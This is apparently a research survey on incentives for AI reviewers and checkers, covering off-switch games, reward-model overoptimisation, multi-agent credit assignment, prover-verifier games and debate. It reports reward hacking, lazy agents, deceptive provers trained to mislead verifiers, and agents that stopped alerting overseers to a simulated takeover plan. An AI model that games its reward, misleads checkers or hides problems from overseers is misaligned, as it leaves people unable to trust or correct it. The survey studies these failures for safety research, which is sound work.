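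The answers must be reliable too. If the designers give the wrong answer with probability e, reporting in the example is worth 7 − 10e, which beats approving only if e is below 30%. If the reviewer is 95% sure that the program is good, e must be below 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also derive the gain from waiting when the machine's belief about V is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

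σ² × (average responsiveness of the person's approval to V) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine).

The more uncertain a robot is, and the more reliable the human's judgement, the more reason the robot has to wait for the human instead of acting alone. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

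The advantage of asking the user before acting can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. The assistant treats every value of the booking between −10 and 90 as equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 (a 0.9 chance of approval × an average value of 45 when approved). If more than about 1.2% of the user's replies are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. Replies can mislead because of a noisy channel, a lie or self-deception.

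Neth also points out that wanting information is different from deferring. If 2% of replies mislead, the assistant could listen to the user's answer and then book the hotel regardless of what she said. Whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs about what she wants. Designers made the assistant uncertain about V because they could not write V down, but specifying the right initial beliefs may be just as hard.

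A machine may also stop deferring to people once it has learned all it expects to learn from them about V, because it then has no reason to keep asking. If it started from bad assumptions, it may then pursue the wrong objective with confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about V. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

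A reviewer often knows things about the program that the designers don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied this problem with an assistant that has code to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following value to both:

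| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore runs some code without asking, even though it shares the user's goal and the user is perfectly rational.

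This is better for the user in the example, but only because the assistant is right about V. If the assistant were wrong, its silence would be dangerous. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the user without loss. However, Garber and colleagues show that adding limited communication can sometimes make the best strategy less deferential. A reviewer's report should therefore include its evidence as well as its verdict.

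Making a reviewer doubt everything wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would report everything. In a version of the off-switch game where the robot receives a noisy hint about the person's preferences, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The more actions it can choose from, the more value it loses by being too uncertain.

### When agreement is the reward

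These models assume that a component aims at V. In some methods of training language models, by contrast, U is agreement. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards each answer that matches the most common one. Developers use these methods when they have no answer key. V is a correct answer, and the most common answer is a reasonable guide to it as long as the model is usually right.

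Suppose the model answers a question ten times. One answer is right, three give the same wrong number, and the other six are all different and wrong. The vote picks the wrong number, but training still correctly withholds the reward from the six scattered answers, so six of the ten rewards are right. After more training, all ten answers give the popular wrong number. The vote picks the same number as before, but now all ten rewards are wrong.

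Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they trained a small Qwen model by majority vote on mathematics problems, the share of correct rewards fell from nearly 95% to about 80%, while the share of questions the majority got right stayed at about 70%.

The CoVerRL method uses the same model as both worker and checker, without an answer key. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label. The model then checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. If it doesn't approve most of them, CoVerRL leaves the problem out of that round of training.

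The checker also learns from the vote. Training rewards it for approving solutions that reach the majority answer and rejecting solutions that reach the rarest answer. Training uses equal numbers of each, so approving everything would earn the checker only half of the available reward, unlike in the self-grading collapse described earlier. When the checker rejects a solution, the model tries again, and training rewards revisions that match the majority answer.

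Averaged over four tests, CoVerRL's final answers were 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points more accurate than those from majority-vote training, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then removed parts of the method in turn. The table shows the smallest model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems.

| Training method | First answer | After checking and revising |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 65.1% | 65.0% |
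| Full CoVerRL | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| Without filtering out doubtful problems | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Without training the checker | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Without training on revisions | 67.1% | 68.4% |

Training the checker mattered most. Without that training, the method did no better than majority vote. Simply discarding problems with low agreement helped at first, but the benefit faded as the model's answers became more alike.

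In another comparison, Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method of training a model to check and revise its work. The verifier collapsed towards "no" instead of "yes", rejecting almost everything, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They attribute this to an imbalance between positive and negative examples, although the two methods also used different training algorithms.

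Even under CoVerRL, the checker missed just over 50% of errors, down from about 78%, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. On problems where more than a fifth of the answers agreed, it missed about 60% of the errors. On science questions outside the training material, one of the three models became slightly worse at checking.

CoVerRL works because the majority is usually right. The checker can learn from most problems what sound reasoning looks like, and use that to reject a popular mistake on another problem. If the majority makes the same mistake on every problem of some type, the checker learns to approve that mistake. CoVerRL can therefore correct occasional differences between U and V, but its training provides no evidence of a consistent one.

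### Why more training problems can make things worse

Mistakes on different problems can add up over a large training set instead of averaging out, and Ding (2026) tries to explain why in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Ding and colleagues (2026) had found that training a model on its own judgements was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but that with 512 or more, the model consistently learned to raise its reward without becoming more accurate.

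Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters. Some changes to a model's weights affect only one problem, while others push all its answers in the same direction, such as towards shorter answers. Consider N yes-or-no problems, with half leaning towards "yes" and half towards "no". If the model answers each problem three times and says "yes" with probability p, the average training push towards "yes" is

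F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below, so the more likely answer to each problem becomes even more likely. At first, the pushes on a shared parameter cancel out. Suppose chance then shifts every problem slightly towards "yes". Until the model is about 79% sure of its answers, the push gets stronger as confidence rises. The push from problems leaning towards "yes" is then stronger than the push from those leaning towards "no", so the shift grows. Above 79%, the push weakens as confidence rises, so the shift shrinks.

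The outcome is a race. Each problem's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training signal, so the time it takes to become confident grows with N. A shared parameter receives a signal from every problem, so the speed at which the shift grows does not depend on N. With more problems, the shift has longer to grow before they become confident. The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F*/F₀)),

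where δ is the size of the initial chance shift, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, F₀ is the push at the starting confidence and F* is its maximum, about 0.096. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts 62% sure of each answer, F₀ is about 0.058. With a numerator of 2.64, the value that best fitted Ding's simulations, this gives about 510 problems. The simulations put the threshold at 536. Above it, the model gave the same answer to every problem. Its reward rose to almost its maximum, while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

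Ding also trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version of the network without a shared direction never collapsed. Adding the shared direction back caused collapse, and the effect grew as the direction's influence increased. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but predictions based on the initial network were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

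One attempted fix in this experiment rewarded the network for balancing its "yes" and "no" answers overall. The network stopped giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance, and its answers now followed another pattern unrelated to the task. Checking only the balance of answers would have missed this failure.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Here U is the reward model's score and V is people's actual preference. Training usually raises both at first. After a while, the language model learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, so U keeps rising while V falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

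One practical way to apply the uncertainty reply is to train an ensemble of reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that U is unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

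For example, suppose an ordinary answer scores 4.5 from all five models, while a misleading one scores 4 from four of them and 9 from the fifth. The misleading answer has a higher average (5 against 4.5) but a lower minimum (4 against 4.5). Its variance is 4, so a penalty of half the variance reduces its average to 3. Both cautious methods therefore choose the ordinary answer. If all five models gave the misleading answer a 9, its variance would be zero and all three methods would choose it.

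Coste and colleagues first used the reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Neither cautious method showed any overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, but averaging the scores did lead to overoptimisation with those faulty labels. When they used the scores to train the language model itself, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

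These results depend on a larger reward model that stood in for V. It replaced people in both labelling the training data and judging the results, so the experiment could not detect answers that the larger model also scored too highly.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Some exploitation remained because all the members made similar mistakes. Even the separately pretrained models had learned from the same preference data.

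Later work has tried to reduce the memory and computing that ensembles need. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to any existing reward model. Developers could use such an estimate more widely, but it can't warn them if the reward model is confidently wrong.

### Near-identical systems and opposed roles

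Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs. Heterogeneity in AI Takeoff Scenarios* (2020) that advanced AI systems are likely to be very similar. Training a system costs far more than running it, so developers have reason to deploy many copies and to imitate methods that already work. If one system's goals differ from what its designers want, the others' goals probably differ in the same way. The designers then can't count on one system to report that another's goals are wrong.

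In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler disputed the assumption that advanced AI systems would act as one. He argued that designers can use systems with different training, knowledge and objectives, and give them opposed roles. A system that succeeds by exposing flaws in another's plan has no automatic reason to help hide them.

The two arguments are compatible, since Hubinger describes what developers are likely to build and Drexler describes what they could build. They disagree about how different the components need to be. Reward models from separate pretraining runs still shared errors, which supports part of Hubinger's concern. But an opposed role changes the reviewer's incentives even if its origin stays the same. In the billing example, a reviewer that earned a point for every confirmed flaw would gain by reporting the stored answers, as long as whoever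 confirmed the flaws looked beyond the tests.

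## What reward makes a component look for flaws?

A reviewer rewarded for confirmed flaws no longer shares the writer's objective. Designers can instead keep one objective and derive each component's reward from it more carefully. Otherwise, even a checker that loses nothing by checking may never learn that checking helps.

### Why a common score is hard to learn from

Credit assignment means working out how much each component contributed to a joint result. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs in each episode, and its score is the sum of their values. The values are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A checker reviews one output, and catching an error in it adds 2 to the score.

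In a single episode, random variation in the other 99 outputs easily hides the extra 2. Averaging over 25 episodes gives a standard error of 2 (10/√25), so the gain from the catch is still no larger than the uncertainty in the average. To learn whether checking raises the reward, the checker also needs episodes in which it didn't check. The benefit reaches twice the standard error of the difference after about 200 episodes of each kind, or about 2,000 of each if the system produces 1,000 outputs per episode.

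Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) show in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that giving every agent the system's reward pushes each one in the right direction on average. However, each agent's training update also reflects chance variation in the other agents' behaviour, so the updates get noisier as the team grows.

### Comparing the score with what would have happened

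David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked on this problem in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001) and related papers. Their remedy, now called the difference reward, gives component i

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ,

where G is the system's score and G₋ᵢ is the score it would have had if component i had taken a fixed default action and everything else had stayed the same.

Suppose the checker's default is to approve without reading. The values of the other 99 outputs appear in both G and G₋ᵢ, so they cancel, and the reward from a single episode now measures the effect of the checker's verdict. The checker receives a reward of 2 for catching the error and 0 for approving. If blocking a sound output lowers G by 1, the reward for a false alarm is −1.

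Raising the difference reward Dᵢ also raises the common score G, because G₋ᵢ doesn't depend on what the component does. If a different verdict raises Dᵢ by 2, it also raises G by 2, so the components still share one objective even though they receive different rewards.

The difference reward removes the free-riding described earlier, because each of the ten reviewers now receives the full 6 for a catch instead of 0.6. Holmstrom's result limits what a firm can pay out of its earnings, but rewards in training are only numbers, so they need not add up to the team's output. The difference reward doesn't move a team out of a poor equilibrium, though. In the documentation game, a worker who starts documenting alone still earns −1.

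Calculating the difference reward requires knowing what the score would have been if the checker had acted differently. This is easy if the score is a simple sum. If later components react to the checker's verdict, the designers have to rerun or estimate everything that follows it. A rerun also has to use the same random draws for the other components. If all 100 outputs are generated afresh, their random variation no longer cancels, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 14, compared with 10 for the score itself.

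The common score, U, must also penalise the flaw. In the billing example, the reviewer's difference reward for reporting the stored answers would be −4, because fewer tests would pass. A difference reward makes a verdict's effect on U easier to see, but it cannot correct U if U doesn't penalise the flaw.

### Credit for a second checker

Suppose two reviewers both report an error, and catching it is worth 2. If either had stayed silent, the other would still have caught it, so each earns a difference reward of zero. This is accurate, because one of the reports was unnecessary, but it makes the value of a backup hard to learn. If the first reviewer misses 10% of errors, the second can earn a reward only on that 10%.

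The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the credit instead. Imagine adding the components one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the score rises as each one joins. A component's Shapley value is its average over all orders. As *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) sets out, this equals

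Φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where n is the number of components, v(C) is the value that a group C achieves, and the sum runs over all groups without component i. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make this division seem fair: equal contributors receive equal credit, irrelevant ones receive none, and the credits add up to the total. In the example, whichever reviewer joins first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 1.

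Dividing credit fairly can reward the wrong choice. Suppose the second reviewer can either repeat the first one's check or read another batch and catch an error worth 0.9. Repeating the check earns a Shapley value of 1 and reading the other batch earns 0.9, so the reviewer earns more by repeating the check, even though this adds nothing to the common score. The difference reward, which is the full system's score minus its score without that reviewer, is 0 for repeating the check and 0.9 for reading the other batch, so it favours the useful choice. Ben-Gal and Tong prove a related general result that, among measures of contribution based on removing agents, only this comparison is guaranteed to push training in the right direction.

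In one test, several copies of a small Llama model answered school mathematics problems, a router chose one answer, and the system graded only that answer. Each agent's reward was the system's shared reward minus an estimate of the router's reward without that agent. For one of the agent roles, this individual reward had 41% as much noise as the shared reward in a team of three and 9% as much in a team of nine.

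With three agents, the less noisy signals did not improve training. With nine, agents trained on their estimated contribution did better than those trained on the common reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one of the higher learning rates, 4 of the 10 agents trained on the common reward ended clearly worse than they had started, while none of those trained on their estimated contribution did. However, the router in that test chose at random and the agents did not interact, so the result may not apply to a worker and a checker.

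Estimating the contribution can also add more noise than it removes. In an experiment with a trained router, the estimate was about 15 times as noisy as the common reward late in training, while the exact contribution would have been half as noisy as that reward. The estimate is noisy because it divides by the router's probability of choosing each answer, which is close to zero for some answers when the router is confident.

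### Agents that stop contributing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied two language-model agents that learned from one final reward. One agent planned how to solve a mathematics problem and the other carried out the steps. Both used the same weights with different instructions, and every turn received credit for the final answer. As training went on, the second agent became what the paper calls a lazy agent, increasingly leaving its replies blank or copying the planner without questioning it.

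The researchers measured laziness by hiding one agent's message from the model and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the message had little influence. During training, the second agent's influence rose slightly at first, then fell almost to zero. On a set of 500 problems, the pair's accuracy was 75.0% before training and 74.4% afterwards. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy only to 75.6%.

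Unlike the ten reviewers, these agents had no effort to save. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training rule, which divides the credit for a run by its number of turns. Each turn gets half the credit in a two-turn run that reaches the right answer, but only a fifth in a five-turn run that does the same. Training therefore favours messages that end the conversation sooner, and runs with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training.

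This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues claim that the rule also favours short runs when both answers are wrong, but their formula implies the opposite, because dividing a penalty by fewer turns makes the penalty on each turn larger. Removing the division also reduced the laziness but did not end it.

They therefore made two further changes. One rewarded messages that influenced the next message, with the influence averaged over similar messages in other runs. They call this Shapley-inspired, although it doesn't calculate Shapley values. The other change let the second agent discard its earlier work and restart, and rewarded it if restarting made the model more confident in a correct final answer or less confident in a wrong one. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

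| Training method | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, original method | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, all three changes | 58.4% | 62.5% |

With the original method, the second agent made the system worse than a single agent. On one difficult set of problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 45.3% without the influence reward, and to 47.9% with the division by turns restored.

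Influence is an imperfect measure of good checking. A false alarm can change the next message as much as a correct objection, and a checker that approves sound work may change very little. A checker rewarded only for influence would therefore have an incentive to object to everything. Zhang and colleagues also kept the reward for the final answer, which should limit this problem.

Other methods also combine shared and individual rewards. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a reward for each agent's role, such as writing code or writing tests, to the team's reward. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a shared reward for accuracy with a Shapley-based reward for each agent and a reward for using tools well. Few methods assign credit to single messages, although a checker's verdict is usually a single message. Chenchen Zhang's survey of 84 selected works, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent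 Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found only one that estimates what would have happened without a given message.

### More review without individual credit

Agents can learn to check each other from a common reward alone. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. Every word any of them writes receives the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward.

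Over 200 training steps, the share of organisations in which at least one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The share of hires with a reviewing role, such as verifier or auditor, rose from 13% to 26%. The organisations also did more reviewing on tasks outside the training set.

Large batches may explain why the noise did not prevent this. Each training step used 200 groups of 16 runs at first, and later as many as 900 groups. In the earlier example with 100 outputs, averaging over 3,200 runs would reduce the standard error to less than 0.2, far below the value of a catch. Zarov and colleagues say that their method needs large batches and that it is unclear whether it would work for hundreds of agents.

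The researchers counted reviews but did not measure how often reviewers missed flaws. They used another language model to identify the reviews, and they did not establish how much the reviews contributed to performance. An increase in reviews therefore does not prove that checking improved.

Reporting to people outside the organisation fell instead. In a simulated plan to take control from human overseers, agents reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run at step 50, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 onwards. In a simulated cyberattack, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the evaluation team fell from 77% to zero. In a third test, about a doctored safety report, the share of agents that told the regulator fell from 68% to about 37% and then partly recovered. The agents almost always refused to take part in the harmful action themselves.

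Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. This would fit the argument about U and V, since a review can raise the organisation's score but a report to an outsider cannot. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they had no comparable model trained as a single agent, so the common reward may not be the cause.

### Advisers who disagree about the facts

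A designer can also keep the goal the same and choose a checker with different expectations. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2008) analyses a decision maker's choice of adviser. The decision maker and the adviser want the same decision in every situation, but they start with different beliefs about which situation they are in. Only the adviser does the work of looking for evidence. He cannot falsify what he finds, but he can withhold it.

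Suppose a manager must decide how many weeks of repairs to allow before a product launch. She and the adviser both want this to match the time the repairs need, and each suffers a loss equal to the square of the error. She expects 10 weeks and he expects 12, each with a variance of 1. A successful investigation produces an estimate s, also with a variance of 1, so each moves halfway from their own expectation to s.

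Without evidence, the manager allows 10 weeks. The adviser thinks this is 2 weeks too short, so he expects a loss of 5 (1 for his uncertainty and 2² for her mistake). With evidence, the manager chooses (10 + s)/2 and the adviser would prefer (12 + s)/2, which is 1 week more. His expected loss falls to 1.5 (0.5 for the remaining uncertainty and 1² for the disagreement), so finding evidence is worth 3.5 to him. An adviser who also expected 10 weeks would gain only 0.5, from the reduced uncertainty.

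Che and Kartik call the additional 3 the persuasion motive. The adviser believes the evidence will probably support him and move the manager closer to the decision he thinks is right. A like-minded adviser lacks this motive because he sees nothing to correct. If μ is the difference between the adviser's and the manager's expectations and ρ is the weight they give to the evidence, the persuasion motive is worth μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ².

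The same disagreement gives him a reason to hide some of what he finds. If he reveals that s is 9, the manager allows 9.5 weeks. He would prefer 10.5, so he does better by saying nothing, because she then allows 10. If she took his silence at face value, he would withhold every estimate between 6 and 10 weeks. He would reveal any estimate below 6, because even he would then think 10 weeks far too long.

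But the manager knows this, so his silence makes her suspect that he found a low estimate. If she thinks he finds evidence about half the time, she allows about 9.8 weeks when he reports nothing. This hurts him if he really found nothing, so he has another reason to search. Che and Kartik call this reason avoiding prejudice, and in the example it adds at least another 0.8 to the value of finding evidence.

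An adviser who disagrees more therefore searches harder but reveals less. Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is always better than none when the adviser chooses his effort. If effort were fixed, a like-minded adviser would be best because he hides nothing. For small disagreements, the persuasion motive that makes the adviser search harder shrinks with the square of the difference, while the manager's loss from hidden evidence shrinks faster, with the cube. The benefit of the extra searching therefore outweighs the loss when the disagreement is small enough.

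An adviser who differs from the manager only in preferences does not have the persuasion motive. Suppose he also expects the repairs to need 10 weeks but always wants 2 weeks more than they need. He has no reason to expect evidence to move the manager towards a longer period. If she can see the result of his search, finding evidence is worth 0.5 to him, the same as to a like-minded adviser. This suggests that telling a checker to play devil's advocate does not by itself create a persuasion motive, because the checker must also expect the evidence to support its side.

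Both additional motives also disappear if the manager lets the adviser make the decision, because the adviser then has nobody to persuade. A checker with the power to overrule the worker may therefore gather less evidence than one that has to persuade somebody else.

### Two advocates instead of one investigator

Another approach is to give components different objectives. In court, different lawyers argue each side, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for this. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model in *Advocates*.

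Suppose a firm can withdraw a payment program, extend it to more customers or leave it as it is. Evidence of flaws favours withdrawal, and evidence of benefits favours extension. If the firm has both kinds of evidence, or neither, it leaves the program alone. Looking for either kind takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. The firm cannot write a contract that depends on effort or the quality of evidence, so it can base pay only on its decision.

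Let x be 0.4, and suppose one investigator receives w whenever the firm changes anything. If he looks only for flaws, he has a 40% chance of being paid. If he looks for both kinds of evidence, he is paid only if he finds exactly one kind, which has a probability of 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search therefore adds only 8 percentage points to his chances. To make both searches worthwhile, w must be at least 12.5K, so his average pay is at least 6K for effort worth 2K. If x is one half or more, no payment of this kind will make him do both.

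Now suppose the firm hires two advocates. One is paid only if the firm withdraws the program, and the other only if the firm extends it. Each is paid when it finds evidence and the other does not, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A payment of about 4.2K is enough to make each advocate search, and each earns K on average. The firm gets the same evidence for 2K instead of 6K.

Each advocate wants a particular decision, even if it is the wrong one for the firm. The model works because an advocate can look only for evidence on their own side and cannot hide or forge it. It also depends on the firm being unable to reward evidence directly. PROVE used a program to reward evidence directly.

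### When advocates search less

Two advocates can become discouraged if they search at the same time for long enough to see each other's results. Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods. If one advocate finds evidence in the first period, the other can no longer win and can at best persuade the firm to leave things as they are. To keep that advocate searching, the firm has to pay for that outcome too. But then the advocates may be paid even if they find nothing, so the firm has to pay more overall to make searching worthwhile.

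Suppose each kind of evidence exists with probability 0.8, and a search finds existing evidence half the time. A search then has a 40% chance of success in the first period and, if that fails, a 33% chance in the second. Each advocate must receive 3K if the firm changes nothing and 6K if their side wins. On average, this leaves each with 1.4K more than their effort requires.

The firm can avoid most of the excess pay by having the advocates search in turn and setting the second advocate's pay after seeing what the first one found. The second then earns money by finding benefits that stop the withdrawal if the first has found flaws, or by making the case for extension if the first has found nothing. If each advocate searches for two periods, the excess pay falls to 0.2K, but the decision takes four periods instead of two. If the firm allows only two periods in total, it pays no excess but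 gets half as much searching.

Adding an opponent can also make advisers search less for evidence when they already care about the outcome. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) models experts who each want the decision maker to believe something, true or not, and who hide unfavourable evidence. In this model, adding another expert makes each one search less, even if the new expert is on the opposite side.

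Suppose an expert wants a firm to believe that a program is faulty. If she reveals evidence of a fault, the firm puts the probability of a fault at 80%. If she is the only expert and says nothing, the firm puts it at 40%, so revealing the evidence gains her 40 percentage points. Now add a second expert, who wants the firm to trust the program. If the program is faulty, he is less likely to find good evidence in its favour, and his failure to produce any makes the firm more suspicious. If the first expert has evidence of a fault but stays silent, she therefore expects his report to raise the firm's estimate, for example from 40% to 50% on average. If she reveals her evidence, she expects the estimate to average 80% with or without him. Her gain from finding and revealing evidence falls to 30 points, so she puts less effort into the search.

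The decision maker may then learn more from one biased expert than from two opposed ones. This result requires each expert to value every percentage point of the firm's belief equally, so it may not hold if an expert only cares whether that belief crosses some threshold. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the decision maker sets the incentives by paying each advocate for a particular outcome, whereas Kartik and colleagues' experts already want an outcome and the decision maker cannot commit to a payment. A designer who adds an opposed checker must therefore also decide how to reward it for searching, because opposition alone may reduce the effort on both sides.

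## When does an adversarial role find real errors?

A component in an adversarial role is rewarded for exposing another component's errors, or for producing errors that a checker must catch. The reward usually depends on a judge's verdict, so the component gains from being convincing whether or not it is right. A checker in this role can therefore search hard and still report flaws that don't exist. The role finds real errors only if telling the truth is the easiest way to convince the judge.

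### A prover, a verifier and the order of their moves

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied a game between two neural networks, a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker verifier that tries to give the right answer. In one task, the verifier must say whether the single plus sign in a 10 by 10 image of red and blue cells is blue. The prover sees the whole image, while the verifier can examine only part of it.

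In each round, the prover looks at the image and sends a message, such as a pair of coordinates. The verifier uses the message to decide where to look, then gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The verifier's reward depends on the probability it gave the correct answer, while the prover's depends on the probability the verifier gave "yes", whether or not that is correct. Both are therefore rewarded for the same verdict when the plus is blue, but when it is red, the prover is rewarded for leading the verifier to make a mistake.

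Anil and colleagues want the verifier to be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. If "yes" means approving a piece of work, a sound verifier has a miss rate of zero against any prover, and a complete one has a false alarm rate of zero when the right prover helps it.

Whether training leads to such a verifier depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first, the verifier adapts to it, and half of the images contain a blue plus. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best estimate of the probability of a plus is 50% for every image. If they reveal something, its estimate might be 90% for half of the images and 10% for the rest. The average is still 50%, but the prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the estimate,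 which rises steeply as the estimate approaches zero. The penalty averages 0.69 with useless messages (−ln 0.5) and 1.20 with informative ones (the mean of −ln 0.9 and −ln 0.1). The prover therefore does best by sending noise, which Anil and colleagues call flooding the zone.

If the verifier commits first, it can adopt the rule "say yes only if I see a blue plus at the place the prover names". The prover's best reply is to point to the blue plus whenever there is one, and when there isn't, no message can get the verifier to say yes. Anil and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes of this game are exactly the complete and sound ones. The verifier must also commit before it sees the image, because otherwise it can choose whichever answer is right for that image without having a method of checking.

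If the prover and verifier commit at the same time, a good method of checking is stable, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover. In that outcome, neither can improve the result by changing its strategy alone, as in the documentation game described earlier. Anil and colleagues still trained their networks this way because the version in which the verifier commits first takes a lot of computation.

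To test the result, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. On the image task, the verifier never accepted a false claim from this stronger prover. They also trained a second verifier with a prover whose objective was always to help it reach the correct verdict. When they later trained a prover to fool this second verifier, it accepted every false claim, because its own training had included no misleading messages and so had never rewarded checking for them.

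### Helpful and deceptive provers

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, optimising only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

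They then trained a prover to play two roles. In both, it earns a reward when its solution convinces the verifier, but the solution must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the deceptive role. The verifier is a much smaller model, and in the main experiments it used about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. They trained the verifier on one half of the problems and the prover on the other half.

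Each round starts by training a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples are solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct. A new prover then trains against this verifier in both roles. Only the collection of examples carries over to the next round, so each verifier learns from the tricks that worked against earlier verifiers.

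The details of the reward mattered. In the version that worked best, a solution earned −1 in either role if the verifier scored it below the average for that problem. If the score was above the average, a correct solution earned that score in the helpful role and lost the same amount in the deceptive role, while an incorrect solution did the reverse. When Kirchner and colleagues tried putting correctness before convincingness, the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

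With the better reward, new deceptive provers needed more and more training to fool the verifiers of later rounds. When the verifiers were a hundredth of the prover's size, the deceptive provers fooled only the first-round verifiers within 8,000 steps. The helpful prover also became more accurate, though less so than the model trained for correctness alone, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

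People who took no part in the training also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. But people became worse at judging the deceptive prover's solutions, whose mistakes had become subtler, so the same training may also produce a system that is better at misleading people. This finding is less certain because it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed.

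Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because a deceptive prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, a common origin both helps the attacker and makes blind spots more likely.

The method needs problems with known answers. Without them, nobody can tell the verifier which solutions were wrong or reward the deceptive prover for being wrong.

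### What debate promises

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a game for questions without known answers. Two models defend different answers. They take turns making statements, and then a person or a weaker model decides who won. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The debaters learn from the verdicts, while the judge usually stays fixed.

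A judge may be able to settle a long argument by checking a small part of it. Suppose one model gives a result for a calculation with 1,024 steps, and its opponent disputes it. The first model then gives its value after step 512. If the opponent accepts that value, the dispute is about the second half of the calculation. Otherwise, it is about the first half. They keep halving the disputed part in this way. After ten divisions in total, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

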